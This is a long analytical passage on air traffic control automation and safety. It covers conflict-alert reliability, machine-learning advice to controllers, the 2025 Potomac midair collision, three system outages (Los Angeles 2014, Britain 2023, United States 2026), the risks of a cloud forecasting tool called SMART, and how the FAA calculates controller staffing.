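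Controllers at the centers with the most false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts, and responses were no slower. Ignoring more true alerts or responding later would have suggested that false alerts dulled controllers' attention. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off.

This is good evidence because it comes from controllers at work rather than in a simulator, but a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a modest effect. The study also covered the short-range conflict alert, which was right about half the time. Controllers might treat the conflict probe's alerts differently, since only 10 to 25% of them were valid in the FAA tests at Washington and Chicago.

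Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the alert's algorithms, with one possible exception. When a conflict was hard to picture, controllers relied on the system more and complied with it less. In this field, reliance usually means trusting a system when it gives no alert, and compliance means acting when it gives one. Controllers may therefore have been less ready to act on alerts about conflicts they found hard to picture.

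Other researchers put the share of unhelpful alerts higher. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of en route conflict alerts and 44% of terminal ones were nuisances, based on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that an earlier FAA study of 607 alerts led to an estimate of 81 to 87%. When controllers in that study acted, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. An alert can therefore be technically correct but useless because the controller has already dealt with the problem.

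### When the software misses a conflict

Missed conflicts may be the more serious problem. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a plan for controllers and pilots to share decisions about separation. In the first experiment, a conflict-detection aid worked reliably, and controllers performed better with less mental effort. In the second, the aid made errors, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. This result comes from one simulated conflict, so it shows that an aid can make controllers worse at finding conflicts that it misses, but not how often this happens.

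Some invented figures show how this could affect a safety assessment. Suppose a controller working alone misses 10% of conflicts and the software misses 5%. If the controller keeps looking just as hard and acts on every alert, the two together miss

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

If the controller relaxes and misses 60% of the conflicts that the software misses, the combined miss rate is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. That is still much lower than the controller's miss rate alone, but six times the rate an assessment would predict if it treated the controller and the software as independent checks.

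Rein and colleagues pooled 12 experiments on imperfect automation and estimated that people do better with an aid if it is right at least 65% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 39% to 72%. Whether the conflict probe reaches that threshold depends on which harmless pairs of aircraft count toward its accuracy.

Researchers are still studying how controllers cope with failing tools. In a 2026 experiment, *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, participants managed a dense simulated sector with more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts at once. They used advanced tools for eight minutes, today's tools for the next eight, and then the advanced tools again with malfunctions. The advanced tools included one that resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds. This design can show immediate reactions to a fault, but eight minutes is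 probably too short to develop the trust that builds up over months. Because the malfunctions came last, tiredness could also explain part of any decline in performance.

### Advice that fits the controller

Controllers can also reject good advice. An earlier European project, MUFASA, found that controllers accepted more advice and performed better when the advice matched their own way of solving conflicts. But some rejected their own earlier solutions when they mistakenly believed these came from software. Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran simulations with 14 controllers to test whether this happened because controllers were inconsistent, were biased against software as a source, or were reacting to how the display presented the solution.

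The EU-funded MAHALO project tested machine-learning advice in simulations with air traffic controllers. Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli report 34 participants, while the number is 35, across two countries, in the project's guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts and trained a model on the results. In the main experiment, controllers received advice from a model of their own style, a model of the group's average style, and a model optimized without regard to style. The advice came with only a basic drawing of the suggested path, a fuller diagram, or the diagram and text.

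How closely the advice matched a controller's style affected how well they resolved conflicts and how they responded to the advice, including whether they accepted it. However, acceptance is a poor measure of oversight, because matched advice may be easier to use but harder to check. A model that has learned a controller's habits has probably also learned some of their mistakes, and the controller is unlikely to object to those.

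Explanations could help with this, and the project treated them as a separate question. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls a system "confusing" if it does the right thing for reasons the controller can't see, and "peculiar" if it does something strange for reasons the controller understands. The most useful test for oversight would be to give controllers some wrong advice and count how often they reject it with and without an explanation. An explanation that makes controllers more likely to accept all advice, including wrong advice, would make the system less safe.

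### The collision near Reagan National

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet from Wichita collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), shows what a conflict alert achieved under pressure.

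One tower controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. Tower procedures said a separate controller should normally handle helicopters from 10 a.m. to 9:30 p.m., but the tower had combined the two positions at 3:40 that afternoon. The NTSB found that enough staff were on duty to keep the positions separate. Arrivals were too close together to fit departures between them, so the controller asked the jet's crew to switch to another runway, whose approach crossed the helicopter's route.

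| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet. They report it in sight and ask to stay clear of it by eye, and he approves |
| About 90 | He has 12 aircraft on his frequencies, five of them helicopters |
| 26 | The conflict alert begins |
| 20 | He asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| 19 | The jet's TCAS warns its pilots of nearby traffic |
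| 17 | He tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone on the helicopter presses a transmit switch and blocks most of the message |
| 15 | The helicopter crew again reports an aircraft in sight, and he approves again |
| 5 | Another airliner calls, and he is talking to it when the aircraft collide |

The alert was a sound and the letters "CA" flashing beside both aircraft on the radar display. Three algorithms can set it off. Some project the aircraft's paths and others consider only their present positions, but the controller sees and hears the same alert in every case. Alerts were common at this tower, with five in the 18 minutes before the collision. In her presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) listed desensitization as a concern.

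The timing is only weak evidence that the controller had stopped paying attention to alerts. He called the helicopter six seconds after this alert began, and for part of that time he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter 16 miles to the west. In a study that the NTSB cites, tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The controller also recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have prompted the call.

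His response was the larger problem. FAA rules required him to warn the crews and, if possible, give them a way out, such as an immediate turn or climb. Instead, he asked the helicopter crew a question without giving the jet's position, and he didn't warn the jet's crew. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have averted the collision. It attributed his choice to workload, since asking a question takes less thought than working out a position and an instruction, and to his expectation that the helicopter crew would keep clear as they had said. But they had probably never identified the right aircraft. The jet was one of five airplanes approaching in the dark, and because of poor radio reception the helicopter crew had missed the word "circling", which would have indicated that the jet was heading for a different runway.

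Two other people in the tower might have helped. An assistant controller, whose job included watching for conflicts, heard the alert while she was writing notes about helicopters. The supervisor, who had been in that position for more than two hours without a break, did not remember the alert. The three people were not independent checks on one another, because they shared the same busy traffic and the habit of letting helicopter crews separate themselves.

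The jet's pilots also got an alert that was too weak. They heard only "Traffic. Traffic." because the jet was too low for TCAS to issue an instruction to climb or descend. In the NTSB's simulations of the accident, a newer system that could issue instructions at lower altitudes cut the risk of collision by more than 90%.

The NTSB placed most of the blame on the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to act on evidence of the danger, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding one another. It also cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots understood how far off their altimeters could be.

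The report made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Two call for making the conflict alert reflect how severe a conflict is and then training controllers to use the new version. An FAA manager testified that software improvements could give each algorithm its own color or sound. If 16 of the 59 alerts in the base-rate example went into a "severe" group and 8 of those were real, half of the severe alerts would deserve immediate action. Only 1.5 of the other 43 would be real, and controllers might start to ignore that group, so the value of the change depends on how rarely a real conflict is left out of the severe group.

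The NTSB also asked the FAA to limit how long supervisors work without a break, give them a tool for judging risk, and make them record why they combine any position with the local controller's. Airlines had been bunching flights around the turn of the hour, and the approach facility delivered arrivals closer together than agreed about 40% of the time. The NTSB recommended limiting the number of flights scheduled in each half hour and making full use of a system that times arrivals.

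This part of the record supports the case for tools like SMART, because crowded schedules added to the workload of the controller who had to prevent the collision. It also shows their limits. The approach facility had not activated the timing system before the accident, although it had been available there for at least 10 years, and even a perfect forecast of arrivals would not have moved the helicopter route.

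### Reviewing a forecast hours ahead

A traffic manager reviewing a SMART suggestion has minutes or hours instead of 26 seconds, which leaves time to call another facility, check the weather or read an explanation. European researchers including Gracia-Berna have tested explanations for both flow-planning advice and conflict resolution.

Learning to judge forecasts usually takes practice with feedback, and managers get less feedback than controllers. A controller can compare an alert with the radar picture and will know within minutes how close the two aircraft came. A manager assessing tonight's traffic cannot see aircraft that have not taken off. If the manager accepts the forecast and reroutes flights, the overload never happens, so the outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

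Suppose a tool issues 100 overload warnings, and 60 are correct. Managers reroute traffic in response to all 100 warnings, and every sector stays within its limits. They would have seen the same result whether 10 or 90 of the warnings had been correct. Some managers may conclude from the result that every warning was right and every reroute worked.

People complain when the tool misses an overload but don't notice a needless reroute, so the supplier has a reason to make the tool more sensitive. Over time, it can produce more warnings and more delay while its reputation improves. Managers also have little reason to refuse a suggestion. Accepting a bad one makes a few flights late for no visible reason, while refusing a good one leaves a controller with too many aircraft and a record of the warning the manager turned down.

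### Restoring the feedback

Refusals are the simplest source of evidence, if the agency records them. When a manager refuses a suggestion, the flights keep their old routes and the predicted overload can still occur. In NASA's first Dallas trial, more than 1,400 candidate flights kept their original routes, and their actual taxi times could show how often the predicted delays occurred.

Managers don't refuse warnings at random. Suppose a tool issues 100 warnings, 60 of them correct, and managers refuse the 20 they find least convincing, of which 6 are correct. Judged only by the refused warnings, the tool would appear to be right 30% of the time, half its true rate. The MUFASA controllers who rejected their own solutions show that people also refuse advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Withholding suggestions at random would give a fair sample. Withholding a suggestion is easy to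 justify when it is a shortcut that would save one flight 10 minutes, but much harder when it is a warning that a sector will be overloaded.

Aircraft counts can help show whether an overload warning was right, even when managers act on it and no overload occurs. Suppose a sector can take 19 aircraft, the forecast is 23, and managers move six flights elsewhere. If 17 aircraft arrive, the forecast was probably right. If 11 arrive, it was probably about six too high, and no flights needed to move. The manager sees no overload in either case, but an analyst can tell the two apart using the original forecast, the list of moved flights and the final count. The list has to include flights that airlines moved for their own reasons. This method can't test a capacity forecast. If managers cut a sector to 12 aircraft because of a storm, nobody learns whether 16 would have been safe.

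The FAA could also run a second forecast in shadow mode, either with TFMS and SMART while both are running or with a new version of SMART before it replaces the old one. Managers' decisions change the traffic, so both forecasts need the same updates about rerouted flights before anyone scores them. The most informative cases are those where the forecasts disagree, for example if one predicts 23 aircraft and the other 16.

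Controllers also need to see how accurate the warnings have been. A new warning could appear with a note that 30 of the last 50 similar warnings in stormy weather were correct. Supervisors could also insert deliberately bad suggestions into training exercises and measure how many the controllers catch. This test can show whether controllers are checking carefully or approving everything, which a high acceptance rate in live use cannot show.

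### Keeping the skill

People who mainly monitor automation can lose attention and situational awareness in the short term, and skill in the long term. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a possible remedy for the lapses in attention. Its system, tested on 14 participants, uses brain signals and eye tracking to estimate how alert a controller is, and adjusts the level of automation to match. Even if the system keeps controllers alert, they can still forget how to do tasks the software has taken over.

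False alerts were harmless at the en route centers because controllers spotted conflicts before the software did. Controllers learn to do this by scanning traffic and resolving conflicts every day. If a machine-learning probe became good enough that they waited for its alerts, they would get less practice at finding conflicts themselves and would be less able to catch the probe's errors.

Rules on minimum practice offer limited protection, since a person can be qualified with little recent practice. The assistant controller at Reagan National was a traffic management coordinator who was working the position to stay qualified. The FAA required at least an hour a month in each position and eight hours in total. In the month before the accident, she had worked about an hour and a half in each of two positions and none in the helicopter position. The NTSB did not name her limited recent practice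 as a cause of the accident.

Traffic managers risk losing the skill of building a plan from the weather forecast, the schedule and their knowledge of local traffic. A facility could preserve some of this skill by having managers write down their own estimate of a sector's traffic before they see the software's. This would take time, but it would also produce a record of which forecasts were better. Without such practice, managers would be less able to plan by hand when the software fails.

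## Three outages: Los Angeles 2014, Britain 2023, United States 2026

Three air traffic outages since 2014 left people to carry on with very different amounts of information and equipment. In Los Angeles a conventional program ran out of memory, in Britain another stopped while processing a valid flight plan, and in the United States new equipment flooded the network that carries radar and radio signals. Machine learning caused none of these outages, but a forecasting tool such as SMART depends on the same kinds of flight plans, networks and backups, so it could fail in some of the same ways.

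### Los Angeles: a flight plan that used up the memory

On April 30, 2014, a U-2, a US reconnaissance aircraft that flies far above airliners, was crossing the airspace of the Los Angeles en route center. Its flight plan was unusually complex and gave no usable altitude. The FAA said in May that ERAM, the center's main computer system, had processed the U-2 as a flight below 10,000 feet. Keeping its route clear of other low-level traffic took so much memory that it interrupted ERAM's other flight processing. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that a controller had entered the usual altitude, about 60,000 feet, but the software still considered every altitude from the ground up.

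ERAM restarted repeatedly. Controllers switched to a backup that still showed them the aircraft, and used telephones and paper slips to pass flight details to other centers. The FAA held departures in the region, and airlines delayed or canceled hundreds of flights. The agency fixed the problem within an hour, then began requiring an altitude for every flight plan and added memory. The altitude rule blocks this particular input. The added memory makes other overloads less likely, but a long enough calculation could still fill it unless the software limits how much a single flight may use.

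### Britain: one flight plan and two identical processors

The British failure began at 8:32 a.m. on August 28, 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest flying days of the year. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, appointed a panel, which reported its findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). A program at the NATS center in Swanwick receives flight plans from EUROCONTROL, extracts the part of each route in British airspace, and passes it on for controllers to use. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The plan described the route partly by waypoints, which are named points on the map, and EUROCONTROL had added more, as it routinely does.

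The program found where the flight would enter British airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected two waypoints near the exit because EUROCONTROL had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville (DVL), on the French coast. The program accepted it because the original plan contained a DVL, but that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program therefore placed the flight's exit from British airspace well before its entry.

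The designers had made the program disconnect when it could not process a plan, so that controllers would not receive false data. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected for the same reason, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process* describes the plan as incorrectly formatted, but the panel found that it fully complied with international rules.

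Staff then had to type in flight plans by hand. Using the seven terminals at Swanwick, they could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 an hour that the automatic system processed at busy times. NATS had to restrict traffic, but the restrictions applied only to aircraft that had not yet taken off from airports in and around Europe, so long-haul flights kept arriving.

Automatic processing resumed at 2:32 p.m., six hours after it stopped, and the last restrictions ended at 6:03. In its own investigation, NATS found that the program's log recorded the time of the failure but not which flight plan caused it, so engineers could not simply remove the plan from the queue. According to a report carried by Newswav (2024), staff contacted a more senior engineer after 34 minutes, but nobody could readily verify the engineer's login details for remote access. About Manchester reported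 that the engineer then took 90 minutes to reach the site. NATS concluded that contacting the software's supplier sooner would probably have shortened the outage.

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights canceled. The panel put the cost to airlines at about £65 million and the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, which supports the decision to stop the program rather than risk false data. NATS first added filters to catch similar flight plans, then corrected the program three weeks after the outage. The panel made 34 recommendations.

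NATS argued that the failure would have been extremely difficult to predict because it required at least six attributes to occur in one flight plan. If six unrelated attributes each appeared in one plan in 16, for example, all six would coincide about once in 17 million plans. But NATS also found that its requirements had included logic that would have handled this plan, and that the manufacturer had accidentally left it out of the code. A more thorough check of the code against the requirements might have found the omission, even if nobody had foreseen a flight plan that included both Deauville and Devil's Lake.

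The program had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without causing a delay. By the 3/n rule used for SMART's 180 reroutes, that record is still compatible with one failure in every 5 million plans, or a shutdown every 20 months at about 8,300 plans a day.

### United States: a device in Arkansas

The FAA's radar and radio signals travel over a telecommunications network that the contractor L3Harris has operated since 2002. L3Harris is replacing the network's copper lines with fiber. The work involves replacing 3,648 routers (devices that direct network traffic) with new ones from Juniper, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise owns. On October 21, 2026, an L3Harris technician tried to install one of the new routers at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed. He tried again on Friday, November 13.

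At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, data began to flood the network. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the rate as 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Even that rate, 200 to 250 a second, made older equipment unstable. The work in El Dorado also appeared to trigger problems at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. Radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centers and several terminal facilities.

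At 3:54 p.m. the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, halting departures. More than 3,500 aircraft were already in the air (Ryan 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Controllers used the frequencies and radar feeds that still worked, and the FAA let medical, military and law enforcement flights continue. L3Harris blocked the El Dorado and Amarillo sites, which stabilized the network, and departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the September 11 attacks.

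The FAA also turned off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers and said it would reconsider its usual practice of doing maintenance at remote sites during the day. The previous nationwide ground stop, in January 2023, also began with contractors' work. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), they deleted critical files from the system that sends safety notices to pilots.

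### Whose fault was it?

On the evening of the outage, Duffy blamed aging analog equipment and said that newly installed digital equipment had kept working. He was asking Congress for money to replace the old equipment, and days later the administration raised its request from $30 billion to $50 billion. Thirteen Democratic senators noted that later information pointed to the new devices instead (Silverman 2026, *FAA router rollout paused as senators press for safety testing*).

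L3Harris said on November 30 that two types of router were incompatible, that a recent change from copper to fiber had made the problem worse, and that it had asked the manufacturer to modify its software. HPE maintains that its device worked as L3Harris had configured it. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said multicasting, which sends the same message to many recipients, was turned on even though the device did not need it for its intended use.

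On December 1, Bedford told a House subcommittee that the FAA's preliminary analysis pointed to improper configuration and a bad installation. He said a fault in the fiber line prevented the router from configuring itself properly. The technician, unaware of the fault, forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). Duffy told a Senate subcommittee the next day that the equipment was not defective and "this was our vendor's error". AVweb reports that he also blamed inadequate network monitoring, acknowledged weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of contractors, and said L3Harris had not yet given the department its logs from the outage.

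All of the later accounts involve new equipment and a flood of messages, but they suggest different remedies. If a technician caused the outage by forcing through a bad installation, better procedures and supervision might prevent another. If the routers are incompatible, even a careful technician could trigger the same flood until the manufacturer changes the software. Both could be true, since a fiber fault might have exposed an incompatibility that did not matter elsewhere. In either case, trouble at a remote radio site should not be able to disrupt 17 centers.

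According to 97.1 The River's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026), L3Harris has not said why this device behaved differently from 68 others of the same model, which were installed earlier and caused no such trouble. The fiber fault in Bedford's account is a plausible reason.

Officials have also said that L3Harris had done this work thousands of times. That was true of replacing copper with fiber in general, but L3Harris had installed only about 400 of the new devices and was operating 69, including the one in El Dorado. By the 3/n rule, the other 68 could have run without a failure even if the true failure rate were as high as 4.4%. At that rate, nearly 160 of the roughly 3,580 devices not yet in operation would fail. A small sample had passed the FAA's tests at its technical center. The senators questioned whether those tests reflected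 real operating conditions, and asked for independent validation and proof that backups would take over. The FAA paused the installations.

### Counting the canceled flights

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on November 13, 9,082 of them by major airlines, and cautioned that the ground stop did not cause them all. *When the Skies Stop* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) gave an early tally of about 4,700. By Saturday, the tracking site FlightAware had counted 9,132, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. That is close to the FAA's figure for major airlines, so smaller operators probably account for most of the difference between FlightAware's count and the FAA's total.

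Reported delays vary even more. IBTimes UK gives FlightAware's count for the day as 7,030, while *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) gives nearly 25,000, also from FlightAware. The larger number may include flights outside the United States.

The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* carried a Reuters figure of more than 18,000 disrupted flights over three days. AVweb reported the same number as canceled flights, which is probably a mistake. The widely repeated figure of 1.5 million passengers matches an estimate by the aviation analytics firm Cirium of how many people were booked on about 11,000 flights due to leave US airports after 4 p.m. that Friday. Some of those people still flew. Cirium also counted 827 diversions by 7:05 p.m., including 670 aircraft that returned to the airport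 they had left.

### Why the FAA ruled out SMART

The FAA had extended SMART to all 22 centers three days before the outage, so reporters asked about it that evening. Duffy said SMART could not have affected the outage because it has no connection to ERAM or to STARS, the equivalent system for terminal controllers. ASI, which built SMART, also denied any link.

Duffy's argument is good evidence that SMART did not directly corrupt controllers' displays. It is weaker evidence about the network, and he made it before anyone knew the cause. More convincing evidence came two days later, when the FAA traced the flood to the new devices and reported that blocking the two sites had stabilized the network.

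Keeping SMART separate protects controllers from its failures, but an outage elsewhere could still disrupt SMART. House Democrats asked in November what would keep air traffic control operating if SMART failed, and the FAA has not answered publicly. For now, flights could keep their filed routes and traffic managers could use TFMS, but they will need another fallback once FMDS replaces TFMS. The FAA has also not said whether SMART kept working on November 13 or what it forecast while departures were stopped.

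### When backups fail together

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables several parts that are supposed to back one another up. Engineers often estimate the risk by assuming that some share β of each unit's failures come from causes that would disable both. If each unit has a probability p of failing, the probability that both fail is about

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The table uses an invented p of one in 1,000.

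| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that both units fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The British backup would have helped if the main computer had broken down, but not with a flight plan that the program could not process, because both processors ran the same logic on the same input. In the US outage, according to Bedford, the backup copper line carried the flood into the network.

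A cloud service can protect against a power cut or a failed server by keeping copies of a forecasting model in several data centers, but every copy would make the same error on the same input. A separately designed forecast, such as the one in TFMS, is a better check, although TFMS probably shares many of SMART's inputs, including flight plans, so some faults could still affect both. People working by hand are more independent, but the British fallback handled less than a tenth of the normal volume.

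### What could happen to a cloud forecasting tool

The middle column of the table lists weaknesses that appeared in the three outages. The right-hand column is inference, since nobody has published evidence of these failures in SMART.

| Weakness | What happened | How it could affect a forecasting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Rare inputs | The U-2 plan and the Los Angeles–Paris plan each stopped a program | An odd flight plan stops the forecast, or puts an aircraft in the wrong sector |
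| Identical backups | Both British processors stopped on the same plan | Every copy of a model makes the same error |
| Lost or stale data | Radar and radio feeds became unreliable at 17 US centers | The forecast omits some flights or uses old positions |
| Tests unlike live use | The British tests did not include the fatal combination, and a sample of the US devices passed its tests | A model does well on ordinary days and fails on an unusual one |
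| Wrong output that looks normal | Did not cause any of the three outages | A traffic manager acts on a believable but wrong count |

The last row may matter most for a forecasting tool. In Los Angeles and Britain, staff knew within minutes that something had failed because the software stopped. In the 2026 outage, controllers had inconsistent radar data. A forecast can be wrong without any such sign. Suppose a sector can take 19 aircraft and 20 are on the way, two of them from one airline. If that airline's data feed fails and the software leaves out its flights, the forecast falls to 18 and no longer shows the overload.

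Old data can have the same effect. If a storm is moving at 30 knots and the weather feed is 20 minutes behind, the storm is 10 nautical miles from where the software places it. According to Bedford, the FAA's existing tools lagged behind the storm that caused the 19 diversions from Reagan National, and SMART would do better only if its own weather data were current. A simple protection would be to display the age of each important feed and withdraw the forecast when one is too old.

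Rare inputs are harder to handle because the safest response depends on what the program is for. Stopping made sense for the British processor, which supplied data that controllers use to manage aircraft. A planning tool could set aside one strange flight plan and continue with the rest, avoiding a six-hour shutdown. But its count would be one flight too low, so it should report which plan it left out. If it set aside hundreds, the forecast would be useless and the tool should stop. The log should also include the input that caused the problem, which would have helped the engineers at Swanwick.

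Testers can look for rare inputs by altering real flight plans, for example by removing altitudes, repeating waypoint names or adding impossible times. They can also cut off data feeds while the tool runs in shadow mode. These tests would not find every problem, but they would cover conditions that an archive of normal traffic mostly lacks. Such conditions occurred on November 13. A model trained on ordinary Fridays might have kept predicting thousands of departures after the FAA had stopped them, unless it received the order as an input. Some aircraft also returned to their departure airports, which the training data would rarely contain.

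According to the newsletter *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop* (Sick of This, 2026), the FAA's one-page description of SMART calls it cloud-based, meaning that it runs on remote servers that users reach over a network. The FAA has not published details of the servers or their backups. A cloud service can usually add memory when a calculation grows, so a U-2 flight plan would be less likely to stop it. But the Los Angeles failure directly disabled the computers of only one center, while a fault in a national service could affect all 22 at once. A faulty update could do the same unless the supplier releases it to a few users first.

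SMART also depends on the specialists in its Washington office. If the office lost its connection, the recommendations would stop for the whole country, even if the servers were working. At SMART's early rate of 3.6 reroutes a day, hardly anyone would notice. The loss would matter much more if traffic managers had come to rely on SMART to run sectors close to their limits, because they might have more flights in the air than they could manage with their remaining tools. The FAA could measure how much traffic they can handle without SMART by switching it off for a few hours on a busy day, with extra staff on hand.

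## The US controller shortage and what a forecast can do about it

The FAA's busiest facilities have few staff to spare for such a test because their controllers already work heavy overtime. At the launch, Duffy said SMART would "reduce stress on air traffic controllers", WWNO reported. Whether it can also ease the shortage depends on how the FAA calculates how many controllers it needs.

### How many controllers are missing

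In May 2026, the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* set a new target of 12,563 certified controllers. A certified controller is qualified to work every position (a single working post, such as the radar post for one sector) at their facility. The FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers in April, roughly 1,560 too few. Under the previous target of 14,633, the shortage would have been about 3,630, so the new target reduced it by more than half.

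The plan also gives a count for September 2025 and a forecast for three years later.

| Group | September 2025 | September 2028 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Certified controllers | 10,694 | 11,312 |
| Certified controllers retraining after a transfer | 1,001 | 1,060 |
| New controllers training at facilities | 2,529 | 3,433 |
| Academy students | 608 | 619 |

GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) counted 13,164 controllers at the end of September 2025, 6% fewer than in 2015. Flights rose about 10% between 2015 and 2024. GAO left out academy students, but its count is still about 1,060 lower than the FAA's. It may also have left out controllers retraining after a transfer. The FAA argues that staffing is ahead of traffic because its total headcount has fallen 3% since 2000 and traffic has fallen 16%. That headcount includes trainees, many of whom cannot yet work alone.

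The FAA spent $53 million on overtime in 2013 and $259 million in 2025, and its overtime rate rose from 1.7% to 7.3%. According to Shepardson, the average controller worked 167 hours of overtime in 2024, or about four extra 40-hour weeks. The FAA concedes that recent levels "far exceed any reasonable use of mandatory overtime". In June 2025, the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, put the shortage at about 3,800 and said 41% of controllers worked 10-hour days, six days a week (NATCA, 2025).

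### Lost hiring years and uneven staffing

The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a congressionally ordered review of the FAA's staffing methods, found that from 2013 to 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers that its own model called for. Budget cuts led to a hiring freeze in 2013. The next year, the FAA changed its hiring process and made applicants who had already passed the screening test apply again. A 2016 law then required it to hire nearly equal numbers from two pools of applicants, and one pool was too small. A 35-day government shutdown stopped hiring and training in the winter of 2018–19. During the pandemic, the academy closed for four months, and some facilities paused training for up to two years.

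The FAA could not control most of these events, but the committee noted that until the pandemic its plans gave little sign that it considered the smaller workforce a problem (National Academies). The FAA lost 400 to 500 trainees because of another shutdown in fall 2025, according to The Daily Record's *FAA proposes to hire 2,300 air traffic controllers in budget request* (2026). The academy stayed open throughout, but the FAA says uncertainty affected candidates' decisions.

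Staffing also varies widely between facilities, which the national total doesn't show. Since at least 2010, about 30% of facilities have been more than 10% below their staffing targets, and about 30% more than 10% above. The committee identified 19 large facilities that were 15% below target. They made up 6% of facilities but accounted for 40% of all delays.

Among the en route centers, Minneapolis had its target of 231 certified controllers in September 2025, while New York had 193 of 281 and Albuquerque 149 of 234. The facility that handles approaches to Chicago had 76 of 100. On November 23, 2026, the FAA stopped flights into O'Hare for about an hour and a half because that facility was short-staffed, delaying more than 170 flights, according to Freedom Bunker's *This System Has Been Fragile* (2026).

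### Calculating how many controllers a facility needs

The basic calculation is

controllers needed = hours that positions must be open in a year ÷ hours that one controller can work them in a year

In one of its methods, the FAA assumes that a controller works 208 shifts a year and averages 5 hours on position per shift, for a total of 1,040 hours (National Academies). The rest of each shift goes to breaks, meals, training and other duties.

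Suppose part of an en route center has six sectors that are all open for 16 hours a day and combined into two for the 8 hours overnight. Each open sector needs one controller, and during the busiest 8 hours a second person helps in each of the six.

hours per day = (6 × 16) + (2 × 8) + (6 × 8) = 160

hours per year = 160 × 365 = 58,400

controllers = 58,400 / 1,040 = 56.2, or 57 after rounding up

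A forecasting tool affects this number only if it changes how many positions are open. A controller with 10 aircraft instead of 15 has less work, but the sector still needs a controller. The table shows the effect of different changes if they happened every day.

| Change each day | Position hours per day | Controllers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic is steadier, but the same positions stay open | No change | No change |
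| Staff combine two quiet sectors for 4 hours | 4 fewer | 1.4 fewer |
| Three sectors manage without the second person for 4 hours | 12 fewer | 4.2 fewer |
| Reroutes force staff to split one sector in two for 2 hours | 2 more | 0.7 more |

For most facilities, the FAA sets its target differently. It estimates the shifts needed on a day busier than 90% of the year's days, then multiplies by an "availability factor" to allow for weekends, leave and other duties. The new factor is 1.87, so removing one shift from that busy day would lower the target by 1.87 controllers. By this method, the national target corresponds to about 6,700 shifts, and SMART would have to make about 830 of them (12%) unnecessary to close the present gap. Steadier traffic on quiet days would not lower the target.

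The FAA might also miss a real improvement. Its estimates of how long controllers spend on each task date from 2008 for towers, 2009 for terminal facilities and 2015 for en route centers. If a new tool reduced the work per flight, the staffing target would not reflect that until the FAA measured the tasks again. The committee concluded that the staffing models do not predict the effects of new technology (National Academies).

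### Why the target fell

The availability factor explains most of the cut in the target. The committee gives the formula as

availability factor = 2,087 / (2,087 − leave − other duties) × 7/5

where 2,087 is the number of paid hours in a year and 7/5 allows for weekends. The FAA's own model used 357 hours of leave and 128 hours of other duties, which gives 1.82. A model that the FAA developed with the union used 384 and 336, which gives 2.14. The two models produced 2024 targets of 12,242 and 14,633.

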